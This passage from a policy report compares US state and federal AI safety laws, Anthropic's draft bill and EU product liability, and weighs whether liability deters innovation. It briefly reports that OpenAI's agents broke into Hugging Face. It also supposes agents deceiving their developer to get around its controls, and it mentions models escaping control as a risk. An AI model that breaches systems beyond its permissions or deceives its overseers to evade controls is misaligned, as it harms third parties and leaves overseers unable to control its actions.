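| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
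| Status | Vetoed | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | The same, and register with the state |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

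Legislators weakened both laws before they were final. They cut SB 53's top fine from $10 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature's analysis. RAISE originally had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The original bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not.

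At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, so a fine of that size can hardly deter a frontier developer. SB 53's incident rules are also narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so the attack would count as a "critical safety incident" only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

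A company can also rewrite its safety plan. The Straits Times reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. SB 53 lets a company make a change like that to its legally required plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that transparency is the right way to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Published plans could also help victims suing for negligence, who could point to a company's failure to follow its own plan. RAISE doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but it preserves their rights under other laws.

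New York may soon go much further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in late October, that would require state-licensed examiners and quarterly reports on how far companies have automated their AI research. Officials could limit the compute used for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Ben Snyder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the resignation of an Anthropic employee, evidently Jacob Coxon, had made these dangers "almost like a kitchen table discussion". If the bill passes, Coxon's resignation will have influenced the speed of AI development more than it has so far.

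### Washington against the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the department has to persuade a court. In April 2026 it took its first case, joining xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May. A federal proposal in July still singled out the old version, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

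There is no public sign of a federal lawsuit against SB 53 or RAISE. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce RAISE on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Congress is a bigger threat to these laws than the task force is, because a federal statute can override them.

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, was introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties. It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

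In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

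Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

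Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company later told legislators that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. The president had banned Anthropic from every federal agency in February, so it has good reason to want a judge between itself and the government. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape. But in June, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026), Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. The draft hardly meets that standard, because it lets evaluators certify themselves.

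In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter bill that would suspend development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Another bill, introduced in July after the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous systems shut down (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

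None of these bills has become law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that don't pass by early January will lapse.

### Europe's product liability rules

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate liability law for AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

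The EU's revised directive on defective products treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

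This should help families in cases like Raine's, since the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. It would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim. It also does not cover harms that exceed a company's assets.

### The argument about innovation

OpenAI's warning about SB 1047 has some economic logic. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion in benefits and $300 million in expected harm, and would earn its developer $200 million. Society would be $700 million better off with the model, but a fully liable developer would lose $100 million by releasing it. A subsidy could correct this while preserving the incentive to be careful, though governments are unlikely to offer one to such rich companies.

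Critics of SB 1047 also worried about its effect on developers who publish their models for anyone to modify, since these developers can't control what others do with the models. Wiener replied that the bill covered only models that were very expensive to train. That limit protected small companies but not Meta, which was releasing large models for free.

Studies of medical devices suggest that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that patents on medical devices fell by about 14% in US states that capped damages, probably because doctors had less reason to want safer devices. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they found that patents on medical implants fell by more than a third after lawsuits drove away suppliers of the materials. Those suppliers earned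 little from implants and had no control over their design, whereas frontier AI developers earn a great deal from their models and decide how to train them. The second study is therefore a better argument for protecting chipmakers and small contributors from liability than for protecting OpenAI.

Companies' threat to leave the state is also weak. RAISE applies to any model developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a company would have to give up its customers there to escape the law. But a developer with no American assets could ignore an American court, and liability would then burden only its competitors.

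### What has changed in frontier training

Lawsuits have changed the training of frontier models by influencing where Anthropic got its books and how OpenAI taught ChatGPT to respond to people in distress. But there is no public evidence that liability has led a company to delay a frontier model, make it smaller or abandon it. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed security failures, and the company did not attribute them to the risk of being sued.

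| Question | Staff letter for SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE | Chatbot lawsuits | Books lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did they demand? | Newsom's signature | Published safety plans and incident reports | Compensation and protection for children | Payment for copied books |
| What changed? | He vetoed the bill | In California, developers must now follow their own plans | Parental controls, limits on minors and retraining | Anthropic paid and agreed to destroy the pirated files |
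| Would it have changed anyway? | No change to explain | Most leading companies already published plans, but could ignore them | Some of it, later | Anthropic had already begun buying books |
| Did the work move elsewhere? | No | No sign of it | Minors can use other chatbots | No |
| How long did the change last? | No change to measure | California's law is in its first year | Too early to say | The settlement covers only past copying |

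As the theory predicts, lawsuits are a more credible threat to companies in the chatbot cases than for catastrophic risk. In the chatbot cases, a family can name the product it blames, and the company can afford to pay. After a catastrophe, victims might be unable to prove the cause or collect damages, and the fines companies have faced so far are too small to make up for the weaker threat of lawsuits.
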